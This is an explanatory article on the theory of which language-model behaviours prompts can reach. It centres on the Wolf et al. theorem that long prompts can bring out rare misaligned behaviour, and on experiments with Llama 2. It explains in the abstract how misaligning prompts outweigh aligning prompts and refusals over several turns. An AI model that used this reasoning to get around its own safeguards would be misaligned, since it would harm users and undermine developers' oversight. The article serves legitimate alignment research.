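# Theoretical results on which language model behaviors a prompt can reach

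## What it means for a prompt to reach a behavior

A language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed afterward. Users then influence the model mainly through the prompt. The theory of prompt reachability concerns which outputs and behaviors a model with fixed weights will produce for at least one prompt.

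Which behaviors a prompt can reach matters for safety and for capability. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a proof that some text always gets past the refusals would show a limit to what that training can achieve. Companies also sell one general model for very different jobs, and some of those jobs may be impossible to get from it with any prompt. Most of the theory dates from 2023 or later and draws on probability, control theory (the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system) and the theory of computation. Some of its theorems seem to contradict each other, largely because "reach" has at least five meanings in this literature.

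### From a context to the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a finite vocabulary $V$, usually with tens of thousands of entries or more. The context is the sequence of tokens that the model conditions on when it produces the next one. In a chat, it includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the part of the answer the model has already produced. The prompt is the part of the context that someone chooses in order to influence the output.

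From a context $x$ the network computes a hidden state, a long vector $h$ of real numbers, and from the hidden state it computes one real number $y_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. In the usual design $y_v$ is the inner product of $h$ with a weight vector $w_v$ that belongs to the token, sometimes plus a constant. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

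$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{y_v/T}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{y_u/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a setting outside the network, and $T=1$ gives the plain formula, as in *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023). In autoregressive generation, the program picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special end token. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

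The program can sample each token at random according to the probabilities, or it can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so makes the model deterministic. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues point out in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) that greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable string. Suppose the most probable first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.4, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. The greedy string then has probability 0.24, and the other string has probability 0.36.

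### Why nonzero probability says too little

In the weakest sense, an output is reachable if it has a nonzero probability of appearing. With an exact softmax, every finite string is reachable in this sense from every context. The exponential of a real number is always positive, so every token has positive probability at every step, and a finite product of positive numbers is positive. If all logits lie between $-M$ and $M$, then at temperature 1 every token has probability at least $e^{-2M}/|V|$, and every string of $n$ tokens has probability at least $(e^{-2M}/|V|)^n$.

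Models give positive probability even to strings that no one would write. A tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way, but other token sequences spell the same text, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give each of these nonstandard sequences a small positive probability too. For most long strings the probability is extremely small. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, there are $10^{4000}$ strings of one thousand tokens, and their probabilities sum to at most one, so the average is no more than $10^{-4000}$. Rounding and truncated sampling produce exact zeros in deployed systems, but otherwise every string has positive probability after every prompt, including the empty prompt, so this property can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) grant that a model could in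 principle generate any sequence, and then look for a stronger notion of reaching a behavior.

### Five stronger senses, on a model with four tokens

A very small model is enough to show that the stronger senses differ. Its vocabulary is a, b, c and d, and its hidden state has two coordinates, $h=(h_1,h_2)$. The logits of the four tokens are $h_1$, $h_2$, $-h_1-h_2$ and $0$, each multiplied by $\ln 2$, so at temperature 1 the probabilities are in the ratio $2^{h_1} : 2^{h_2} : 2^{-h_1-h_2} : 1$. The starting context is one token, a or b, which represents a user's input. Someone may place a one-token prompt, c or d, in front of it, and the model then emits one token. The last column of the table uses a behavior score of $+1$ for a, $0$ for b and $-1$ for c and d.

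| Prompt, input | Hidden state | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | P(d) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a | (−1, 1) | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | −1/3 |
| c, b | (−1, 2) | 1/12 | 8/12 | 1/12 | 2/12 | −1/6 |
| d, a | (1, −1) | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 |
| d, b | (2, −1) | 8/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 2/12 | 5/12 |

**The greedy continuation.** Bhargava and colleagues call an output reachable from a starting context if some prompt makes the model produce it. They assume greedy decoding, which makes the model deterministic, and exclude the trivial case in which the prompter writes the desired output into the text. In the toy model, prompt c makes the greedy output b and prompt d makes it a, whichever input follows, so the reachable set is {a, b} from either starting context.

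Tokens c and d are both missing from it, but for different reasons. The hidden state (−3, −3) would give c a probability of about 98 percent, but no allowed prompt leads there. No hidden state makes d the single most probable token. The first three terms of the ratio multiply to 1, so their sum is at least 3, and d can have at most a quarter of the probability, at which point all four tokens tie. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable. Their example also has four classes and two dimensions, with the weight vector of the impossible token inside the triangle formed by the other three. A user who samples will still see d quite often. After prompt c and input a, it has probability 2/9, so ten independent draws include it at least once in about 92 percent of cases.

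**Probability near one.** Soatto and colleagues define a set of sentences that the model reaches with probability at least $\theta$, and reserve the word "controllable" for the case where $\theta$ is close to 1. They require this only of "meaningful" sentences, which are those that one could assemble from segments found on the Internet. For a single string at temperature 1, reach with probability near 1 is strictly stronger than greedy reach. A string with probability above one half must have a token with probability above one half at every step, so greedy decoding also produces it. The converse is false. In the table, b is the greedy output after prompt c and input a, but no token there has probability above 2/3, and sampling misses b more than half the time. Temperature also changes the probability of reaching a string, though it does not affect greedy reach. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 1/4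 in that row raises the probability of b from 44 to 89 percent with the same prompt.

**An expected score past a threshold.** Often nobody cares about one exact string. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give every sentence $s$ a score $B(s)$ between $-1$ and $+1$ for some behavior, such as politeness, and take the average over what the model generates after a prompt $s^*$:

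$$B_P(s^*) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid s^*)}[B(s)]$$

A model is "$\gamma$-prompt-misalignable", for a negative $\gamma$, if for every $\epsilon > 0$ some prompt pushes this average below $\gamma+\epsilon$. Their theorem about long prompts concerns this quantity. The strength of this property depends heavily on $\gamma$. If the average falls below $-1+\epsilon$, then sentences with a score of zero or more have total probability below $\epsilon$, so for small $\epsilon$ the bad behavior is nearly certain even if no particular bad sentence is likely. An average of $-1/3$ guarantees much less. In the toy model, the context c followed by a reaches this average, but greedy decoding would output the harmless b.

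**Computing a function.** Here the behavior is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts a function as reached when a single prompt works for every input on which the function is defined. Given the prompt followed by the input, the model must generate text from which a simple decoding step extracts the right answer. On these inputs, the toy model can compute only the functions "always b", under prompt c, and "always a", under prompt d.

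**A given hidden state.** Researchers can also change the hidden state directly, for instance by adding a fixed vector to it while the model runs, which is called activation steering. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any prompt would have produced the same state. In the toy model, the allowed contexts produce only four points in the plane, so no prompt reaches any other state. Setting the state to (10, −5) by hand gives token a a probability of 99.9 percent, while the best prompt achieves only 2/3. But an unreachable state can still have a reachable output. For example, no prompt produces the state (3, −2), but its greedy output is a, which prompt d also produces.

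### One prompt for all inputs, or one for each

Definitions of reach also differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". In control theory the prompt may depend on the starting context. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, separate reachability, which starts from one given context, from controllability, which requires the same set of outcomes to be reachable from every starting context. Controllability has this form:

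> for every target output $y$ and every input $x$, there is a prompt $u$ such that the model gives $y$ on $x$.

Computing functions has another:

> for every function $f$, there is a prompt $u$ such that, for every input $x$, the model gives $f(x)$ on $x$.

The toy model is controllable on {a, b} under greedy decoding, because for either input, some prompt makes it output a and some prompt makes it output b. If the task is to answer a with b and b with a, prompt c gives the right output for input a and prompt d for input b, but neither works for both. A prompter can therefore always get the right answer only if they know the input when they choose the prompt.

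Reaching every function from inputs to outputs can take far more prompts than reaching every output. With $M$ possible outputs, $M$ prompts can be enough for controllability. With $N$ possible inputs, there are $M^N$ functions, and a deterministic model needs a separate prompt for each. For two outputs and twenty inputs, controllability can take 2 prompts, while reaching every function takes 1,048,576. When inputs can be arbitrarily long, there are uncountably many functions but only countably many finite prompts, so no model could cover them all. Qiu and colleagues claim that prompts can reach the computable functions, of which there are countably many.

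The order also affects how much the model must compute, because a prompt chosen after the input may contain the answer, which the model then only needs to copy. Qiu and colleagues rule this out by noting that a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs. They also limit the steps that encode the input and decode the output to linear time, which is too little for those steps to compute every function in the model's place.

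### Constructed, generic and trained models

Theorems also differ in which weights they cover. The universality theorem of Qiu and colleagues states that a suitable transformer (the network design behind most current language models) exists. They construct it by hand, choosing its weights so that it executes programs written in the prompt, and they assume exact arithmetic. This establishes what the architecture allows, but not whether training on ordinary text produces weights with anything like that property.

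A theorem might cover all weights, but such claims tend to fail because of trivial exceptions. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) observe that a network with every weight at zero computes a constant. They also note that a result about some weights gives no assurance that training will find them. They therefore use "almost always", which means that the property may fail only on a set of weights with zero volume. The inputs in their theorems are freely chosen vectors, not text, so the results do not transfer directly to prompts made of tokens.

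*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves such a generic theorem. It shows that for almost all weights, two different prompts never give the same hidden state at the last token. The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights. For the transformers the paper considers, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. The proof therefore only has to construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states, which implies that almost all settings do. The paper also shows that gradient descent from random weights has probability zero of landing in the exceptional set after any finite number of steps. Exceptions can still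 be constructed by hand. If two tokens have identical embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the network's input, then replacing one token with the other leaves the hidden state unchanged.

The argument works because a collision is an exact equality, which almost any small change to the weights destroys. Greedy reach depends on inequalities, which survive small changes. In the toy model, d's weight vector stays inside the triangle when all four vectors shift slightly, so the weights that make d impossible fill a positive volume. The weights that let every token win also fill a positive volume, so neither outcome holds for almost all weights. For the same reason, Jiang and Haghtalab's proof that a bare attention layer is "not almost always surjective" means only that the weights for which surjectivity fails have positive volume, and these may still be a minority.

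The remaining option is to inspect the particular model. Grivas and colleagues do this for unargmaxable tokens by checking whether any hidden state $h$ satisfies $w_t \cdot h + b_t > w_i \cdot h + b_i$ for token $t$ and every other token $i$, where the $b$'s are the added constants. These inequalities are linear, so linear programming can either find such a state or prove that none exists. The seven language models they examined had no unargmaxable tokens, but 13 of 143 translation models had some, mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries. Finding a suitable hidden state doesn't show that any prompt produces it. Bhargava and colleagues search for the prompts themselves in trained Falcon and Llama models. Each prompt that works shows that one output can be reached from one starting context, but a failed search doesn't show that the output is unreachable, because the search covers only a small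 part of the possible prompts.

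## The theorem that a long enough prompt brings out an unlikely behavior

Training can make a bad behavior rare, but that may not protect a model against someone who chooses the prompt. Wolf and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. If a model's distribution over texts contains an ill-behaved part that differs enough from the rest, then some prompt makes the whole model behave like that part, however small its initial weight. The prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of how rare the part is.

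The theorem's guarantee covers only the average behavior score, between −1 and +1, of the first sentence a model generates after the prompt. To cover longer answers, one could use paragraphs as the unit instead, which would change the values of the constants below.

### A model as a mixture of two components

Before anyone prompts it, a language model assigns a probability to every text $s$. Wolf and colleagues write this probability as a weighted sum:

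$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$. The motivation is that training text comes from many sources, some toxic and some polite. If each source contributes its own distribution, one can sort the sources into a good group and a bad group, and $\alpha$ is the total weight of the bad group. The unprompted model's average score is the same weighted sum of the two components' average scores, so if $\alpha$ is tiny, the unprompted model behaves almost exactly like $P_+$.

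The formula alone places no restriction on the distribution, because one can split any distribution this way, for instance into two identical components. The theorem depends on two further conditions. One is that the average score of $P_-$ stays at or below some negative $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. The other is distinguishability, which requires the two components to keep generating different text as the text gets longer.

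Wolf and colleagues looked for evidence of something like this split in the hidden states of Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fed in statements from the desired and undesired sides of about 100 behaviors and trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the last token. The classifier distinguished the two sides with an average accuracy of about 95 percent. The researchers use this separation to derive an approximate split of the model's output into a good and a bad part. But the derivation covers only the probabilities of a single next token, and the theorem needs a mixture over whole texts, so the separation supports the premise only indirectly.

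### How a prompt changes the weights

Suppose the model has received a prompt $s$ and now generates a sentence $s'$. The probability of $s'$ given $s$ is $P(s\,s')/P(s)$. Inserting the mixture into the numerator and the denominator gives

$$P(s' \mid s) = w(s)\,P_-(s' \mid s) + (1-w(s))\,P_+(s' \mid s), \qquad w(s) = \frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

The prompted model is again a mixture of the two components, but the weight of the ill-behaved one is now $w(s)$ instead of $\alpha$. The change is easier to see in terms of odds:

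$$\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. A prompt that is a thousand times more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by a thousand. The rule holds for any model whose distribution over whole texts is the mixture, whether or not the network carries out Bayesian inference internally. It also holds when a user writes the prompt, since the formula treats the prompt as the beginning of a text that the model might have produced by itself.

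The weights can shift quickly. Suppose $P_-$ writes a rude sentence 90 percent of the time and $P_+$ only 1 percent of the time, with every sentence independent of the others, and let $\alpha$ be 0.001. Each rude sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by 90, so its weight rises from 0.1 percent to 8 percent after one rude sentence, 89 percent after two and 99.9 percent after three. The starting weight $\alpha$ differs from the probability of the behavior. Without a prompt, the model opens with a rude sentence about 1.1 percent of the time, and about 92 percent of those openings come from the well-behaved component.

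Distinguishability puts a number on how much an average sentence moves the odds. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of one distribution from another. One draws outputs from the first distribution, takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each output, and averages. All logarithms here are natural. $P_-$ is $\beta$-distinguishable from $P_+$ if, for texts $s$ of any number of sentences written by $P_-$,

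$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_-}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] > \beta$$

In the example, a rude sentence adds 4.5 to the log odds and a polite one subtracts 2.3. Since $P_-$ produces nine rude sentences for every polite one, the average gain is 3.8 per sentence, and the condition holds for any $\beta$ below that.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that, under these conditions, the model is $\gamma$-prompt-misalignable. For every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings its average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

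$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof begins with texts of $k$ sentences sampled from $P_-$. The log ratio $\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$ of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its sentences, each conditional on the sentences before it. By distinguishability, each term exceeds $\beta$ on average, so the sum exceeds $k\beta$ on average. At least one text must therefore have a log ratio above $k\beta$, and this text serves as the prompt.

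By Bayes' rule, the well-behaved component has weight at most $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}e^{-k\beta}$ after such a prompt. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the average score of the prompted model differs from that of $P_-$ by at most twice this weight. Wolf and colleagues choose $k$ so that $e^{-k\beta} = \alpha\epsilon/4$, which makes the difference smaller than $\epsilon$. Since the average score of $P_-$ is at most $\gamma$ by assumption, the prompted model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$. Solving for $k$ gives the length in the theorem, though $\log 2$ would suffice in place of $\log 4$.

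The theorem shows only that a suitable text exists among those $P_-$ might write. Someone who wants to use such a text still has to find it, and they cannot sample from $P_-$, the ill-behaved component, to do so.

The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be above zero. If training removed the ill-behaved component completely, $\log(1/\alpha)$ would be infinite and the bound would give no finite prompt length. The main objections to the theorem concern whether a nonzero probability of bad behavior implies a component with the required properties.

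### Seven sentences against odds of ten trillion to one

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of $\log(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With the values least favorable to the prompter, $\log(1/\alpha) = 30$ and $\beta = 5$, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $(30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 \approx 6.7$, so seven sentences are enough.

The table shows an idealized prompt in which every sentence adds exactly 5 to the log odds. The last column assumes that the ill-behaved component always scores −1 and the well-behaved one always +1.

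| Sentences in the prompt | Log odds of $P_-$ | Odds, $P_-$ to $P_+$ | Weight of $P_-$ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 1 to 11 trillion | 0.00% | +1.00 |
| 1 | −25 | 1 to 72 billion | 0.00% | +1.00 |
| 2 | −20 | 1 to 490 million | 0.00% | +1.00 |
| 3 | −15 | 1 to 3.3 million | 0.00% | +1.00 |
| 4 | −10 | 1 to 22,000 | 0.00% | +1.00 |
| 5 | −5 | 1 to 148 | 0.67% | +0.99 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.00 |
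| 7 | +5 | 148 to 1 | 99.33% | −0.99 |

The odds grow by the same factor with each added sentence, but almost all of the change in behavior happens between the fifth sentence and the seventh. An evaluator who tried prompts of up to five sentences would see a bad answer less than once in a hundred tries and might conclude that the model was robust.

Lowering $\alpha$ is an inefficient way to defend a model, because the guaranteed length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. If further training made the ill-behaved component a million times rarer, that length would rise only from seven sentences to ten. Changing $\beta$ has a larger effect. Halving it to 2.5 would double the guaranteed length to fourteen sentences.

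Wolf and colleagues show that the argument also holds if the divergence per sentence shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer, as long as it stays above $\beta/|s|^{\eta}$ for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where $|s|$ is the number of sentences so far. The evidence from $n$ sentences then adds up to at least $\beta n^{1-\eta}$, which still grows without limit. The prompts have to be longer, however: with $\eta = 1/2$, the example needs 46 sentences instead of 7.

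### Aligning prompts, conversations and selecting the best answer

Deployed models rarely face a user's prompt with an empty context. Operators usually put standing instructions in front, which Wolf and colleagues call a preset aligning prompt. In their model this text counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, and the user has to outweigh it. Theorem 2 bounds the cost for an aligning prompt $s_0$ drawn from $P_+$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $s_0$, there is a misaligning prompt of length

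$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right) + \frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

(The theorem as printed has $\delta$ in place of $\epsilon$ inside the bracket, but the proof gives $\epsilon$.) The new constant $\beta'$ is an upper limit on how much evidence for $P_+$ an average sentence of the aligning prompt supplies. The constant $\sigma$ limits how much the evidence varies, by keeping the variance of the log ratio over $n$ sentences below $n\sigma^2$. The final 1 counts an opening sentence with a negative score. The components only have to be distinguishable after such a sentence, because they may produce similar text until the behavior comes up. The proof also assumes that $P_-$ is always more likely than $P_+$ to produce a negative sentence.

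The required length grows in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt. In the example, adding ten sentences of standing instructions, with $\beta'/\beta = 1.5$, $\sigma/\beta = 0.35$ and $\delta = 0.1$, raises the guaranteed length from 7 sentences to 27. Standing instructions help, but the theorem still guarantees that some prompt can overcome any fixed set of them.

In a conversation, the model's own answers also enter the context. While the well-behaved component has most of the weight, the model's replies probably come from it. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model refuses, the refusal raises the odds of the well-behaved component again. Theorem 3 shows that the user can still succeed, but needs extra text roughly in proportion to everything the model has said, again with the factor $\beta'/\beta$. The user can spread this text over many turns, so no single message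 has to be very long. By this bound, a model that explains its refusals at length gives the user more text to outweigh than one that declines in a single sentence.

Developers can also generate several answers and let a scoring program pick the best one. Theorem 4 covers this best-of-$n$ selection and adds only $\log n$ to the bracket in Theorem 1. The selected answer is bad only if all $n$ answers come from the ill-behaved component, which happens with probability $w(s)^n$. For a large $n$, the weight $w(s)$ must therefore be very close to 1, but each further sentence in the prompt reduces the remaining gap by a factor of $e^{\beta}$. In the example with a thousand answers per prompt, the probability that all of them are bad is 0.1 percent after seven sentences and 96 percent after eight. The proof assumes a perfect scoring program, so the user's task would be easier with a real one.

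Theorem 5 goes beyond existence. It bounds how long a text must be so that most texts written by $P_-$ work as misaligning prompts. A text sampled from $P_-$ brings the average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it is longer than both

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{4\sigma^2}{\beta^2\delta}$$

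The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its average. Doubling the length means that a text whose sentences happen to carry less evidence than usual still tends to work. In the example, with $\sigma/\beta = 0.35$, fourteen sentences work at least 90 percent of the time. With $\sigma/\beta = 1$, the upper end of the range that Wolf and colleagues suggest, the bound is forty sentences.

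### The test on Llama 2

No one knows how to extract the components from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. They started with Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model toward answers people prefer. To get a substitute for $P_-$, they trained this model further on statements from the undesired side of one behavior. The main text reports results for agreeableness, and an appendix repeats the experiments for anti-immigration views.

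To estimate $\beta$, the researchers used the unmodified chat model in place of $P_+$. They had the ill-behaved model generate texts of increasing length, then estimated the KL divergence between the two models' continuations of each text. For agreeableness, the divergence stayed above about 20 at every length, which gave $\beta = 20$, $\beta' = 30$ and $\sigma^2 = 50$. These estimates come from continuations of eight tokens. The divergence over the start of a sentence can't exceed the divergence over the whole sentence, so the value per full sentence may be higher.

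A separate experiment tested whether the chat model converges to the ill-behaved one. Here the chat model took the place of the full mixture $P$. According to the theory, the KL divergence of the chat model from $P_-$ should obey

$$D_{KL}\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s)\big) < \log\left(1 + e^{\log(1/\alpha) - \beta|s|}\right)$$

The right-hand side starts near $\log(1/\alpha)$, falls by about $\beta$ with each sentence and then flattens near zero. The measured divergence also fell toward zero as the prompts got longer. The two components should have even odds after $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences, and a straight line fitted to the first three sentences gave a value of about 3 for this ratio.

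The researchers then tested behavior directly. They sampled ten prompts of at least ten sentences from the ill-behaved model, collected 32 answers from the chat model after each sentence, and classified each answer by hand as good or bad based on its opening sentence. After one sentence, all the answers were good. The share of good answers fell with longer prompts, and the drop came at about the length expected from the fitted ratio. Llama's default aligning prompt delayed the drop by about one sentence. Theorem 2's upper bound on this delay is longer than that even for a one-sentence aligning prompt, so the bound was loose in this case.

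The agreement supports the mechanism, but less strongly than a prediction made in advance would. The value of 3 comes from a line fitted to the same model on the same kind of prompt, so the experiment shows that the divergence and the behavior change together. The format of the text also mattered. To estimate $\beta$, the researchers chose a format in which the chat model resisted the undesired behavior, because it had to play the well-behaved part. For the convergence experiment, they chose another format, in which similar statements did misalign the model at the lengths they tested. Different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two formats can describe this difference, but the theory gives no way to predict them.

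The choice of format and of comparison model also explains why the paper contains several values of $\beta$.

| Measurement | Model compared with the ill-behaved one | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence that persists, agreeableness | Llama 2 13B chat, as $P_+$ | about 20 |
| The same after a neutral text and one negative sentence | Llama 2 13B chat, as $P_+$ | about 20 |
| Divergence that persists, anti-immigration | Llama 2 13B chat, as $P_+$ | about half the value for agreeableness |
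| Decline of the divergence | Llama 2 13B chat, as $P$ | slope fitted, with $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ about 3 |
| Decline of the divergence | Llama 2 13B before preference training, as $P$ | 1 to 2 |

If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30, a ratio of 3 implies that $\beta$ is between 6 and 10 for the chat model in the convergence experiment. This is consistent with the paper's appendix, where $\beta$ is five times smaller for the model before preference training. The general range of 5 to 20 includes these values for the chat model. The ratio $\beta'/\beta$ also varies. It is 1.5 based on the persistent divergence for agreeableness, below the paper's general range of 2 to 3.

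Wolf and colleagues conjecture from the factor of five that preference training lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$. The model would show the bad behavior less often by itself, but each sentence of a misaligning prompt would push it further toward that behavior. As an invented example, suppose training raised $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 6 to 30 and $\beta$ from 1 to 5. The ill-behaved component would become 26 billion times rarer, while the guaranteed prompt length for $\epsilon = 0.1$ would fall from ten sentences to seven.

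The evidence for the conjecture is weak. The prompts for the model without preference training used the plainer text format, so the comparison changes both the training and the format. Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open.

### Later work on how evidence accumulates

No one knows whether a language model can be guaranteed not to behave harmfully. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists this question among the fundamental problems of alignment theory. *Mission Impossible* (2024) analyzes jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's trained refusals, under different statistical assumptions. It splits each prompt into a concept and a query, assumes that the correct answer depends only on the concept, and uses this split to limit what an attacker can change. Other researchers have kept the Bayesian framework and measured how quickly examples in a prompt shift a model's behavior.

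Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, model a prompt that contains $n$ examples of a task. Each task has a prior weight, and each example multiplies the odds between two tasks by a constant factor, as each sentence does in the idealized prompt above. The researchers fitted the resulting curve to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. It fitted about as well as two power laws and a logistic curve, none of which assumes Bayesian inference, so the researchers do not claim to have proven that language models are Bayesian learners. On small models trained on artificial text, however, the Bayesian curve had the lowest error when predicting the rest of the data from the first 5 percent.

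Arora and colleagues' results bear on the conjecture about preference training. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning lowered the fitted prior weight of unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples the weight still rose until it leveled off near its maximum. They conclude that tuning reduced the prior probability of harmful behavior without reducing the model's ability to learn it from examples. This is consistent with a lower $\alpha$ but does not show a higher $\beta$, so the $\beta$ half of the conjecture still depends on the Llama 2 comparison.

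In the paper's small models, moderate fine-tuning on one favored source of text mostly changed the prior weights. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, also changed what the model had learned about each source, including the favored one. A theory in which training only adjusts $\alpha$ would not account for this second change.

The assumption that every example counts equally looks doubtful in the measurements by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers in the manner of some persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often it then answered yes-or-no questions in the same manner. The log odds of the persona after $N$ examples followed the form

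$$b + g\,N^{1-r}$$

where $b$ is the starting value, $g$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $r$, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly further examples lose force. This is the form that Wolf and colleagues derived for a divergence that shrinks with length. The constant-$\beta$ bound would then be too optimistic about short prompts, although a long enough prompt would still shift the model. The behavior again changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveled off.

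Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector to its hidden states. Over a moderate range of strengths, steering shifted the log odds by an amount that did not depend on the number of examples, so it acted like a change in $\alpha$. The fitted formula predicted the number of examples at which the persona would overtake the default behavior, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values. The test used new steering strengths but the same personas, so it does not show that the formula can predict when an untested behavior will emerge.

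If steering acts like a change in $\alpha$, a fixed amount of it only lengthens the prompt needed to overcome it. A developer who could adjust the strength to each prompt would do better. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) applies the behavior score to steering and derives that strong enough steering can in principle produce an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt. The derivation assumes that the added vectors shift the last hidden state in a direction that separates good answers from bad ones. The same paper finds that helpfulness is highest near zero steering and declines as the vectors grow, so a developer who counters longer prompts with stronger steering gets less helpful answers.

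## Why nonzero probability alone does not guarantee elicitation

The theorem is narrower than its usual summary. In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues say that misaligning prompts exist "for any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", but only "within the limits of this framework". In conference slides, they drop this qualification and conclude that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned" by a long enough prompt. This is false as a claim about all models, because some very simple models write bad sentences with positive probability, but no prompt makes those sentences more likely.

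In the theorem, $\alpha$ is the weight of a component that keeps producing the bad behavior however long the text gets. The slides also describe $\alpha$ as the probability of the bad behavior without a prompt, but a behavior can be fairly common even when no such component has positive weight.

### What the premises require

The mixture premise by itself costs nothing. Take any distribution $Q$ over texts and any positive $\alpha$ below 1 such that $P(s) \ge \alpha Q(s)$ for every text $s$. Then $Q$ can serve as $P_-$, and the remainder $P - \alpha Q$, divided by $1-\alpha$, is $P_+$. With the second premise, that $P_-$ stays bad after every prompt, this amounts to one condition:

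There is a persistently bad distribution $Q$ and a constant $\alpha > 0$ such that $P(s) \ge \alpha Q(s)$ for every text $s$, however long.

The condition is strict if "after every prompt" is taken literally. A component that gives dangerous answers to questions about weapons but harmless answers to questions about cooking would fail it. The proof requires less, because it uses the bad score only after one particular text that $P_-$ itself could have written. A component that misbehaves on a single topic would therefore be enough if it also stayed on that topic. The fixed $\alpha$ is harder to relax because the inequality has to hold at every length.

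### A model that does not respond to its context

Suppose a model writes a bad sentence with probability $p$ and a good one with probability $1-p$, whatever the context contains. If bad sentences score −1 and good ones +1, the average score is $1-2p$ after every prompt. With $p = 0.01$, the average is 0.98, and no prompt can lower it. A user who samples 100 one-sentence answers still has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one bad one.

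Building $P_-$ from all the texts that begin with a bad sentence doesn't work, because this component doesn't stay bad. It has weight $p$, but after its first sentence it behaves like the whole model and scores 0.98.

A component that writes only bad sentences stays bad, but its weight over a horizon of $N$ sentences can be at most $p^N$, because the model produces an all-bad text with only that probability. A component that also writes some good sentences must still write a bad one more than half the time at every step to keep a negative average. It therefore gives the all-bad texts a total probability above $(1/2)^N$, so its weight must be below $(2p)^N$. For $p = 0.01$ and a hundred sentences, this is less than $10^{-169}$. Over texts of unlimited length, the weight must be zero.

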